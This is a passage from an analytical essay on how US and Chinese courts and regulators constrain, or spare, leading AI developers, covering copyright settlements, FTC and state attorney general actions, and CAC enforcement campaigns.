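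A company in this position has good reason to settle even if it expects to win. A 5% chance of owing $72.4 billion has an expected cost of $3.6 billion, more than twice what Anthropic eventually agreed to pay. Anthropic told the appeals court that the class put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle regardless of the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). Although this is a complaint about fairness, it is also evidence that American law binds.

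### What the $1.5 billion paid for

The two sides agreed on settlement terms in August 2025, so the case ended without a verdict. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on July 20, 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites a calculation that each claimed work will receive about $3,127 after fees and expenses, usually split equally between author and publisher. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027, but three appeals filed in August, two of them about lawyers' fees, could delay the payments.

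Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, and certify in writing that it has done so. It has 30 days after final judgment to destroy them, or longer if it still has to preserve the files as evidence (Ropes & Gray, *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement*, 2025).

Anthropic does not have to destroy any models. One objector asked for that, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that the request went beyond the settlement. Anthropic stated in the agreement that it had not trained any commercially released model on the LibGen or PiLiMi files. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained some models on parts of both collections, so both can be true only if Anthropic never released those models commercially.

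The owners gave up claims over Anthropic's copying and training up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over what its models produce and over anything it did from that date on. The company received no licence for future training. Alsup had already held that training was fair use, so Anthropic's exposure to damages came from how it had obtained the books.

If lawfully buying and scanning a used book costs $20, the settlement cost 150 times as much per work, or $3,000. At that ratio, piracy is cheaper on average only if the chance of having to settle is below 1 in 150.

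Anthropic had changed course before anyone sued. It started buying books in early 2024, and according to the class certification order, its models suffered a "performance hit" when it stopped training on pirated copies. The company seems to have accepted this loss for legal reasons, although it kept the pirated files.

### Fifty state enforcers

A state attorney general can demand documents from a company, sue it in state court, and seek a penalty for each violation and an order to change the product. Under many state consumer laws, the attorney general can prove a violation by showing that the company's statements were likely to mislead people, without proving what any particular customer lost. Voters elect most state attorneys general, and the president cannot order them to drop a case.

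Having more enforcers raises the chance that at least one will act. If each of the fifty state attorneys general independently had a 5% chance of suing over some practice, the chance of at least one suit would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. With a single national regulator equally likely to sue, the chance would be 5%.

State attorneys general coordinate their lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, using the same outside lawyers and large identical passages. They allege that the company made unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety, especially to parents, and collected children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued in June, so OpenAI now has to defend itself in nine state courts. No court has ruled on these allegations. But seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans,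 which suggests that a Republican president's enthusiasm for AI does not protect a developer from the president's own party. Congress could protect developers by overriding state law.

### Consent orders and deleted models

Federal enforcement is slower because the FTC can usually fine a company only for breaking an earlier order. Its consent orders often last twenty years and may require a company to delete data, submit to outside audits and report to the agency. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 order.

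The FTC has also made companies delete models. A company that deletes only the data it took unlawfully keeps much of the benefit, because the model has already learned from it. In 2021 the agency accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum agreed to delete the algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A year later the diet company WW agreed to do the same with algorithms built on data from children under 13.

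Deleting a model could cost a leading developer more than any fine. If the model brings in $4 billion a year and a clean replacement takes three months to train, the company would lose $1 billion in revenue, plus the cost of computing for the retraining.

But neither Everalbum nor WW was a leading developer, and both orders were settlements. With a large language model, the regulator would have to show that the unlawful data was used in training. Even then, a judge might hesitate to order the whole model destroyed because a tiny share of its training data was unlawful. Developers also replace their models so often that an order naming one version might arrive after the company had retired it. To be effective, the order would have to cover later models trained on the same data.

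The Copyright Act also lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* requested such an order in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft. Under Alsup's reasoning, training does not infringe, so the newspaper could not get the order for training alone.

### When Washington takes the company's side

The cases that authors and news publishers have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft are the clearest test of whether American courts will rule against companies that the government supports. Judge Sidney Stein is hearing them together in New York. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department told Stein in a formal statement that training language models on copyrighted works is fair use. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports the department's argument that requiring paid licences would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive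 disadvantage".

Matthew Sag, a law professor who agrees with most of the Justice Department's statement of interest in the OpenAI lawsuits, calls it a huge victory for OpenAI but notes that the judge "is still free to ignore it" (Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). The cases were then approaching summary judgment, when a judge can decide issues without a trial (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*).

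ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search tool for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. In March it told the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, that allowing fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security (Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026)). In September it drew the judges' attention to the same Justice Department statement (Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*), but it lost on September 29.

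In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that its editors attach to opinions. The lower court found that 2,243 headnotes were plainly copied. The appeals court agreed that the copying was not fair use, because ROSS had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

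The ROSS ruling shows that judges will not automatically defer to claims about national competitiveness. It is weak evidence that they would issue a ruling that ruined a national champion, because ROSS had already shut down and nobody in the federal government needed it to win.

The ruling may not help authors much either. ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing opinions, and Montgomery-Reeves noted that it was not generative AI. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) takes the rightsholders' view that the reasoning threatens chatbot makers too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision for misapplying merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The ruling does not bind Stein, whose court is in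 a different circuit, or the judges in California who handle many of the other AI cases.

### Immunity and free speech

Harmful output raises different problems from copying. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so people usually cannot sue a social network over a user's post. If it covered chatbots, many suits over dangerous advice would fail at the start.

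Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act probably doesn't cover most chatbot answers. A chatbot composes its answers, and the law doesn't protect a company that helps create the content. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the immunity. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law in Congress, have taken the same position. Developers can argue that the model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to a user's prompt. That argument is more plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it plays a character.

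The free-speech defence is more serious. American courts have repeatedly dismissed suits in which plaintiffs blamed a song, film or game for a suicide or a killing, partly because the First Amendment protects such works and the public's right to receive them. A developer can argue that a chatbot's words deserve the same protection.

An early ruling went the other way. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She let most of the case proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. But she could still have changed her mind on fuller evidence, and a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed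 the question.

Section 230 and the First Amendment give OpenAI little defence against the main claim by the attorneys general, which is that the company misled people about its product. Section 230 does not apply because the statements at issue are OpenAI's own, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising.

### Arbitration and causation

OpenAI's terms require most American consumers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and to give up class actions. If a developer misuses the data of a million people and each loses $20, a class action is worth $20 million. Hardly anyone will go to arbitration alone over $20. The clause mainly affects privacy cases brought by users, where it prevents the kind of class action that made *Bartz* dangerous to the developer.

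An arbitration clause in a company's terms has less effect on claims by plaintiffs other than adult users. Authors whose books a company pirated never accepted its terms. Attorneys general have not accepted them either, and the Supreme Court held in 2002 that an employee's arbitration agreement did not bind a federal agency that sued the employer. Minors can often cancel their contracts.

Causation is the harder obstacle for injured users. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, has to show that ChatGPT's design contributed to his death. OpenAI denies that it did, saying that he had been at risk for years and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for a suicide, though they make exceptions when it was foreseeable. Discovery can help a family if it turns up internal warnings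 about that risk.

Copyright owners who claim statutory damages don't have to prove they lost anything. American law therefore threatens developers most when they unlawfully copy registered works, and its effect is much less certain when a chatbot hurts someone.

### Delay and settlements

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, observes that ROSS was already bankrupt when the trial judge ruled against it in February 2025. The appeals court ruled more than a year and a half later, and the case still did not end. *Bartz* moved much faster, settling a year after the complaint, but largely because Judge Alsup pushed it towards an early trial.

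Delay makes a penalty cheaper. At a 10% annual discount rate, a $1.5 billion penalty due in five years is equivalent to paying about $930 million today. The product also stays on the market in the meantime. Anthropic, for example, released seven further versions of Claude between March 2023 and the fair use ruling.

A settlement also lets a developer pay to avoid a ruling that could bind it and its competitors. Anthropic's petition to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, was ready for a decision when the parties settled, so the appeals judges never considered whether the class was proper. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* describes the outcome as avoiding "the precedent the rest of the industry is dreading".

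Other plaintiffs can still use the case. Lawyers can cite Alsup's orders elsewhere, though no judge has to follow them. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have sued separately, according to Writer Beware. The lack of precedent also leaves developers at risk, because one that still has pirated books on its servers cannot know whether a jury would award $750 or $150,000 for each.

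## The view that both governments spare the companies they want to win

A third view is that officials often don't want to enforce the law against their country's leading AI companies, whereas both earlier arguments depend on their wanting to. On this view, each government sees AI as a contest with the other, so its regulators pursue fraudsters, small apps and (in China) political content, but stop where enforcement would slow a company that might win.

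The rivalry shapes policy in both countries. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, quoted in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), said that China does not want strict laws to weaken companies' incentives to innovate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites an Axios report that every move by President Biden's senior officials "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

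But a government can think of AI as a race without being lenient toward its own companies. Biden's officials tried to win mainly by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and the FTC brought its case against Rytr, the seller of an AI writing tool, during his administration.

### Regulators with other interests

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, has made the fullest argument about China. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she points out that the Chinese state sets AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data, buys their products and also regulates them. Because the state has a lot to lose if its regulators damage the industry, Zhang doubts its commitment to strict rules.

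The case for leniency grew stronger in 2023, when American export restrictions made it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips and China's economy slumped. Privacy violations and job losses from AI had not become serious threats to political stability. Uncontrolled speech might become one, so Zhang expects the state to stay strict about political content.

Zhang also argues that Chinese AI rules work partly as signals. Agencies and courts have wide discretion, so they look for hints of what the leadership wants. A regulation that calls for "tolerant" supervision is a signal to be lenient, even if it also imposes many duties. Eleven companies got approval for their services within about two weeks of the generative AI measures taking effect in August 2023. When Zhang wrote in early 2024, nobody had yet used China's new AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company liable for an infringement.

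The Chinese state can invest in an AI company without controlling it. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, find that the government typically holds a minority stake in private AI companies and leaves daily management to others, often the founders. They consider local governments more important, since these compete to attract AI companies. Shenzhen, for example, has set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for AI research and model training. Local officials' careers depend partly on growth and technological progress, so they have personal reasons to accommodate promising companies.

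The US government has some of the same conflicts. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The FTC is supposed to protect consumers from these companies, but its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has linked the agency's AI policy to President Trump's goal of "expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence" (FTC, 2026).

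However, Zhang thinks the two systems differ. American companies face plaintiffs' lawyers whom no agency controls, and *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom* (Zhang, 2025) credits the courts and the states with making American regulation more resilient.

### What China removed from its 2023 rules

The CAC published a draft of the generative AI measures in April 2023 and the final version in July. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which lets readers compare the two versions clause by clause.

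| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Use outside public services | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the company offers no service to the mainland public |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" | Take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Quality of training data | Ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve these qualities |
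| Security assessment | Every service for the public | Only services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Profiling | No profiling of users from what they type or how they use the service | Ban removed |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Illegal output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Take corrective measures such as retraining; no deadline |
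| Fine set by the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The deleted fine mattered least, because its maximum of 100,000 yuan was only about $14,000 (BNN Bloomberg, 2023), or 1% of today's top fine under the Cybersecurity Law. It also applied only where no other law set a penalty, and only if the company refused to correct the problem or the case was serious. Regulators kept the power to suspend the service, and a suspension would cost a large developer far more than the fine.

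The original accuracy duties were impossible to meet, so the changes to them are less generous than they look. No developer can guarantee that all of a language model's answers are true, or that billions of web pages are accurate and objective. Sun and Zeng make this point about the training data in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. If the regulator had kept the draft wording, it would have had to ban the industry or leave its own rule unenforced.

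Dropping the ban on profiling and the duty to prevent adults from becoming too dependent on a chatbot is better evidence of a concession to business, because companies could have obeyed both rules. But the Personal Information Protection Law still restricts how companies use personal data, and protection against dependence returned in 2026 for human-like chatbots.

Some changes made the measures stricter. Providers must now report illegal content to the authorities and may not collect unnecessary personal information. According to Sun and Zeng, they must also supply data and technical support during an inspection, whereas the draft required only descriptions.

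Sun and Zeng attribute many of the revisions to comments from legal experts and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The CAC also had to share responsibility for the final measures, which it issued with six other agencies, including the ministries in charge of economic planning and science. Zhang concludes that officials who favoured development had gained an advantage over those who wanted control, and quotes a Chinese legal scholar as saying that "the failure to develop AI is the biggest threat to our national security". Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the ‘Interim Administrative Provisions’*, note that the final text also cites China's law on scientific and technological progress as a legal basis, which the draft did not.

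Companies have continued to push back. In ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes how drafters of the national safety standard dropped a compulsory blacklist of data sources. Ding expected the draft rules on companion chatbots to soften as well, particularly a duty to use training data that reflects "core socialist values". The government described the final rules as "prudent and inclusive", according to MLex's *China sets rules for companionship AI, balances oversight with innovation* (2026). Yet the rules were strict enough that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed user-made characters from their main chatbots.

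The revisions that weakened the draft show that the government cared about the industry's growth, but they don't show whether regulators used their remaining powers once the measures were in force.

### Chinese courts and local officials

Some Chinese judges openly take the industry's needs into account. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a picture made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could be copyrighted because the user had put enough original work into the prompts and settings. The presiding judge, Ge Zhu, later said that such protection would encourage people to create with AI. Zhang treats the ruling as part of China's lenient approach, but the dispute was between two individuals, so the court did not excuse any AI company from liability.

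A more relevant case is a February 2024 decision by a Guangzhou court, which found that an AI service had infringed copyright by generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and ordered its operator to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). The court limited what it demanded of the company because it reasoned that the industry was still young and that judges should not burden providers with excessive duties, but it still held the company liable.

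Local governments have gone further. Cheng and Lim describe how Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis commercially in 2022, before China had a national law on who is liable for accidents. Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024, when one collided with a pedestrian. Meituan began commercial trials of delivery drones in Shenzhen in 2021 but received approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023. These examples involve vehicles, and the central CAC has more control over chatbots. But local cyberspace offices handle the first stage of a chatbot's filing, and their cities have the same interest in attracting AI companies.

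Cheng and Lim also cite research suggesting that politically connected companies are more likely to get lenient treatment. One of the studies found that Chinese companies spend more on entertainment and donations when local leaders change. This shows that managers value good relations with officials, but not what the companies get in return.

### The FTC and the Rytr reversal

The US government put its instruction to go easier in writing. In the AI Action Plan, it ordered the FTC to review every investigation begun under the previous administration, as well as all final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, for burdens on AI innovation.

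The Rytr order, which the FTC set aside five months later, was part of a settlement with the company. In its original complaint, the FTC had alleged that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive people, and that it was unfair to offer a service that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy.

According to DiResta, the commissioners found no violation in the complaint because it did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing itself, that the product was inherently deceptive, or that the company knew or had reason to know that users would break the law with it. They concluded that the order therefore burdened innovation without benefiting the public.

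Supporters of the third view can point out that the FTC acted only after the White House had told it to look for such orders. But Ferguson had dissented from the original case in 2024, before Trump returned to office, arguing that a tool isn't illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud. So he probably would have wanted to drop the order anyway. Rytr is also a small company, and Washington doesn't need it to beat China. The reversal helps leading developers mainly because its reasoning also applies to the tools they sell, which users can abuse too.

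The FTC still brings AI cases. Those that DiResta describes mostly concern false promises, such as inflated claims about how much customers could earn with an AI product, and none is against a company that trains a leading model. This fits the third view, but the FTC had also sued sellers of dubious business opportunities for decades before any of them advertised AI.

The FTC denies being selective. "We don't get to pick and choose what laws we like," it told the Senate in April 2026 (*Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). In the same testimony, it asked Congress to restore its power to recover money for consumers, which the Supreme Court had taken away in 2021. The FTC would have little reason to request that power if it wanted an excuse for doing nothing.

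### Federal action against state AI laws

State attorneys general can sue without federal permission, so federal leniency protects developers only if the states also hold back. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to limit state regulation of AI. As the order required, the Justice Department created a task force in January 2026 whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and to withhold some broadband funding from the states that have them.

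The order also gave the FTC 90 days to publish a statement on when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" (Moriarty, 2026). In a proposal published on July 1, 2026, the FTC argued that a developer may be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers a model's answers towards ideological goals, because users expect the model to aim for accuracy. The FTC also argued that a state law that forces companies to alter their models' output is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal law. Its example was Colorado's AI law, which is meant to prevent discrimination by automated systems.

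The argument has a weakness, because under the FTC's own proposal a company can avoid deceiving its users by telling them clearly that it designed the model to pursue other goals. A developer could then alter the output as Colorado requires, disclose this prominently, and obey both laws. If so, the FTC would have to show that the state law obstructs a federal purpose in some other way. A policy statement also only announces how an agency interprets the law, and a court does not have to agree.

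The proposal would also expose some developers to enforcement. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would use it to pursue companies that distort their systems' output. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the agency would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough, and warns that vague rules would let officials put improper pressure on developers. A company that fits its models to the administration's politics might then have less to fear than one that does not, but this favouritism would be different from helping American companies beat Chinese ones.

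By the summer of 2026, federal pre-emption of state AI laws was still mostly a proposal. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. Congress can override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House published a framework for legislation in March 2026, which EPIC (2026), a privacy group, criticized on the grounds that it "protects AI companies, not people". When the FTC's comment period closed at the end of July, the EFF still objected that the agency could not displace state AI laws without Congress.

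States could still act against AI companies even if the campaign against state AI laws succeeded. The October suits against OpenAI accuse the company of misleading the public, which was illegal long before states had any AI laws. The executive order also exempted child safety laws from its proposal that Congress override state AI laws. Still, the effort to remove state laws suggests that the White House expects them to constrain companies.

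### A year without enforcing the TikTok law

The TikTok law is the clearest recent case of an American government choosing not to enforce a statute. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business or lose access to US app stores and hosting services. Companies that kept serving the app could owe $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of $850 billion for about 170 million American users.

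The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, and the ban took effect two days later. On January 20, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days under strict conditions, but Trump kept renewing the pause until a new joint venture took over the American business in January 2026. For about a year, Apple and Google faced no penalties for conduct that Congress had banned. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to both companies that they had broken no law and that the department was giving up any claims against them.

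This was forbearance on a far larger scale than in the Rytr case. Legal doubt can't explain it, because the Supreme Court had just ruled, and neither can a lack of staff, because everyone could see that the app was still available.

But the law had nothing to do with how companies train or run AI models, and the pause does not fit a policy of helping American companies beat Chinese ones. It protected Apple and Google from enormous penalties, but it also benefited ByteDance, one of China's leading AI developers. The episode shows that an American president can suspend a law for a year with little resistance, but it is weaker evidence that officials do so for AI companies because of the race with China.

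### Enforcement that the view does not predict

Both governments have also acted in ways that would be unexpected if the third view were correct. The CAC's 2026 campaign against unlawful AI products dealt with thousands of services. In the United States, the FTC sent AI companies new investigative demands in October 2026, and attorneys general from both parties have sued developers. The American cases are still at an early stage, but officials who wanted to spare the companies would not have started them.

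China has also shown that it will punish companies it needs. Between 2020 and 2022, regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group and imposed sanctions across the technology industry. The crackdown reduced the value of major Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion. In an interview with The Wire China, Zhang says Chinese regulators tend to do too little, then too much, and then ease off again.

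This cycle makes Zhang's argument harder to test, because a quiet year can count as the lenient phase and a harsh year as the correction. To make useful predictions, Zhang would have to specify in advance what ends the leniency, such as a scandal, a threat to social stability or a change in the economy.

Leniency might also hurt the industry it is meant to help. Zhang (2023) warned that shielding large companies from accountability could entrench their dominance and eventually stifle innovation. A government that wanted its AI industry to win could therefore have good reasons to enforce the law, especially if foreign customers distrust companies that break it at home without being punished.

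### Telling forbearance from other causes

A regulator that hasn't acted against a leading developer may be sparing it, or it may lack investigators, doubt that it would win in court, or be slow. The table lists the evidence one would expect in each case.

| Reason for inaction | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Forbearance | The regulator penalises small companies but not leading ones for the same conduct, on equally good evidence |
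| Lack of staff | Cases against leading companies increase when the regulator gets more investigators |
| Legal doubt | The regulator leaves small companies alone too, and acts after a court settles the question |
| Ordinary delay | Cases arrive after about as long as similar cases against large companies in other industries |

Counting the small and large companies punished cannot by itself show that a government spares the ones it wants to win, because an understaffed agency will also prefer small targets, which have fewer lawyers and settle sooner. A fairer comparison needs violations that are equally easy to prove whatever the company's size, such as missing labels on AI-generated images, which an inspector can check for in minutes. If the CAC fined small apps for missing labels but only summoned a large developer's managers for a talk, lack of staff would not explain the difference.

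Even this test may not settle much, because there are so few leading developers. Suppose a regulator fines 60% of the small companies it catches breaking a rule, but catches three leading developers doing the same and fines none of them. That would suggest favouritism, though under equal treatment it would still happen 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). With six developers and no fines, the chance would fall to 0.4%.

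Shortages of staff and technical skill limit enforcement in both countries. Cheng and Lim say that Chinese local officials want AI companies' investment but also often lack the technical capacity to supervise them. A month before its duties under the Take It Down Act began, the FTC told the Senate that it was still looking for people to enforce the law, which covers the removal of non-consensual sexual images. Delays are also common. The FTC issued its statement against state AI laws almost four months after the executive order's deadline, even though the agency's leaders supported the statement and it served the president's own policy.

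For American cases, investigations already under way may provide the most useful test. If the FTC closes one into a leading developer, the key evidence is whether its staff had recommended a complaint and what reason the commissioners gave for rejecting it. Documents that would show this sometimes become public, as Bondi's letters to Apple and Google did after a freedom of information request. In China such documents rarely become public, so outsiders have to infer the CAC's motives from the cases it chooses to publicise.

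## Whom Chinese regulators and courts have punished

Chinese regulators act against thousands of websites and apps every year but rarely fine them. In 2025 cyberspace authorities summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for regulatory talks, fined 521, issued 1,646 warnings and shut down 9,637 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China builds cyber legal framework with over 180 laws, regulations* (2026). These figures cover the whole internet, so they don't show how often regulators punish AI services, let alone the developers of leading models.

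Xinhua's *China intensifies law enforcement in cyberspace* (2025) gives 11,159 summonses and 4,046 sites warned or fined for 2024. Both kinds of action fell by nearly half in 2025, while closures stayed near 10,000, so regulators did not become more active overall in the year the labelling measures took effect. Companies may have behaved better, or regulators may have left more of the work to the platforms.

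A warning is the mildest formal penalty under Chinese law. Summoning a company for a talk is not a penalty, and ordering it to correct a problem usually isn't either. A company that receives only these three measures therefore has a violation on its record but has not been fined. In 2025 regulators held about eleven talks for every site they fined.

### The 2026 AI campaign

Much of China's internet enforcement happens through campaigns, in which the central authorities order a few months of inspections and removals on one theme. The CAC started one against the misuse of AI in April 2026. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists targets ranging from disinformation to low-grade content nicknamed "digital swill". Officials also planned to check whether large models had completed their registration.

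By early July, local offices had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, removed over 6 million pieces of content and acted against 26,000 accounts, according to the CAC's notice on the first phase. They had also taken down nine open-source datasets, the only figure in the notice that directly concerns training data.

The 14,000 "products" include websites, apps and agents. Agents here are often chatbots with a persona or task, which users can build on a larger company's platform. MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026) reports that Shanghai alone took more than 14,000 agents offline between May 13 and June 26, after its regulator told 17 major platforms to review themselves. If the national total includes Shanghai's agents, nearly all of the 14,000 products were agents on a few platforms. The total would then be poor evidence that thousands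 of companies launched services without filing, since someone who makes a chatbot on another company's platform would not normally file for it. But the CAC and the Shanghai office may have counted differently.

In September the CAC reported action against more than 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts, and the removal of 5.61 million pieces of content (Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026)). The content figure is lower than July's, so these figures can't be running totals for the whole campaign. They probably cover the second phase, which focused on false information, impersonation and harm to minors.

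The CAC mentions leading developers in both sets of results, but as examples of good conduct. In July it said that Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking and that Zhipu checked conversations in which a user's intent changes partway through. It also said that MiniMax was blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, and that DeepSeek had added checks for malicious samples in its training data. In September it reported tighter review of training data and output for ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot.

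These companies may have acted because regulators pressed them in private, since so many are unlikely to have improved their controls during the same campaign by coincidence. But a regulator that wanted to spare its leading companies would also publish notices like these, which praise DeepSeek and announce penalties for small apps.

Regulators and police also punish users. In February 2026, regulators penalised 13,421 accounts in an action against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode (2026). *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* (Jiang, 2026) describes a woman in Sichuan whom police punished for posting a fake news story. She had generated it with ByteDance's Doubao model and posted it on ByteDance's Toutiao platform.

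### ByteDance's labelling failures

The main public action against a leading developer came on April 28, 2026, when the CAC announced that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI-generated content effectively. The products were Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating and talking to virtual characters; and Jimeng, which generates images and video. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the products had violated the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI and labelling. Local authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel".

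The CAC announced no fine and, as Reuters noted, gave no details of the penalties. It is unclear who punished the staff. In a case against a small company in Jiangsu, the CAC used a similar phrase right after saying that officials had ordered the company to correct the problem. The phrase may therefore mean that officials told the company to discipline its own employees.

ByteDance did suffer publicity that most small offenders avoid. The CAC named all three products, though it often leaves the names of small companies out of its published cases.

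In May 2025 a cybersecurity notification centre under the Ministry of Public Security listed 35 apps, including Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's chatbot Qingyan, that it said had collected data unlawfully. According to the centre, Kimi collected personal information not directly related to the app's functions, and Qingyan collected more than users had authorised. The list shows that government testers examine leading developers' apps, but the centre announced no fines, and a test result is not itself a penalty under the Personal Information Protection Law.

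### Smaller operators

On September 15, 2026, the CAC published ten recent enforcement cases, only two of which concern AI services. The others include a Chongqing property company that scanned customers' faces and a Shanghai company that sent personal data abroad. In *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026), HexCode, who writes a newsletter on Chinese data law, picks out four of the ten that companies should study.

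The first AI case involved a Sichuan company that ran a chat and image generator inside WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. The company had not added visible or hidden labels and had skipped the required security assessment. Regulators ordered it to take the service offline.

The second case involved the company in Jiangsu, which ran two websites that gave users access to several other companies' models. It had skipped the security assessment too, but regulators only warned it and ordered corrections. HexCode's lesson is that a company can't assume the developer of the underlying model has met all the legal duties.

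According to the CAC's notice of September 15, regulators fined six of the eight companies in the other cases but neither of the AI companies. They fined two of the six, along with the responsible managers, for security holes through which sensitive files were or could have been stolen. The CAC did not publish the amounts.

Local regulators have treated other small AI services much the same way:

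- In December 2025 regulators in a district of Chongqing ordered an AI platform to fix its content controls by a deadline and formally warned the responsible staff. Its chat function had produced prohibited material (MLex, MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025)).
- Chongqing's regulators have also penalised four AI providers under the generative AI measures and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*.
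- In Shanghai, some generative AI services had to suspend operations pending a review because they had skipped security assessments. Li, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, adds that their output had included pornography and violence.

A different agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation, which polices unfair competition, issued one of the few fines with a published amount. It fined Shanghai Entropy Cloud Network Technology 62,692.70 yuan (about $9,200) for deceptive marketing of AI services (Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 62’692.7 fine*).

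In the labelling cases, the small Sichuan company lost its service, while the larger ByteDance received warnings and kept its products. In November 2025 the CAC had removed some apps from app stores over labelling and given others warnings and correction orders (Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*).

The cases differ in more than company size, so the apparent favouritism may have another explanation. The Sichuan company had no labels and no security assessment, whereas the CAC accused ByteDance of labelling ineffectively. Regulators can also order a large company to correct a problem and check that it does, which may be harder with a tiny operator. The Jiangsu company received only a warning, although it was small too. The comparison gives the third view some support, but a few published cases can't show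 that ByteDance was treated differently because of its size.

### Prison for the operators of Alien Chat

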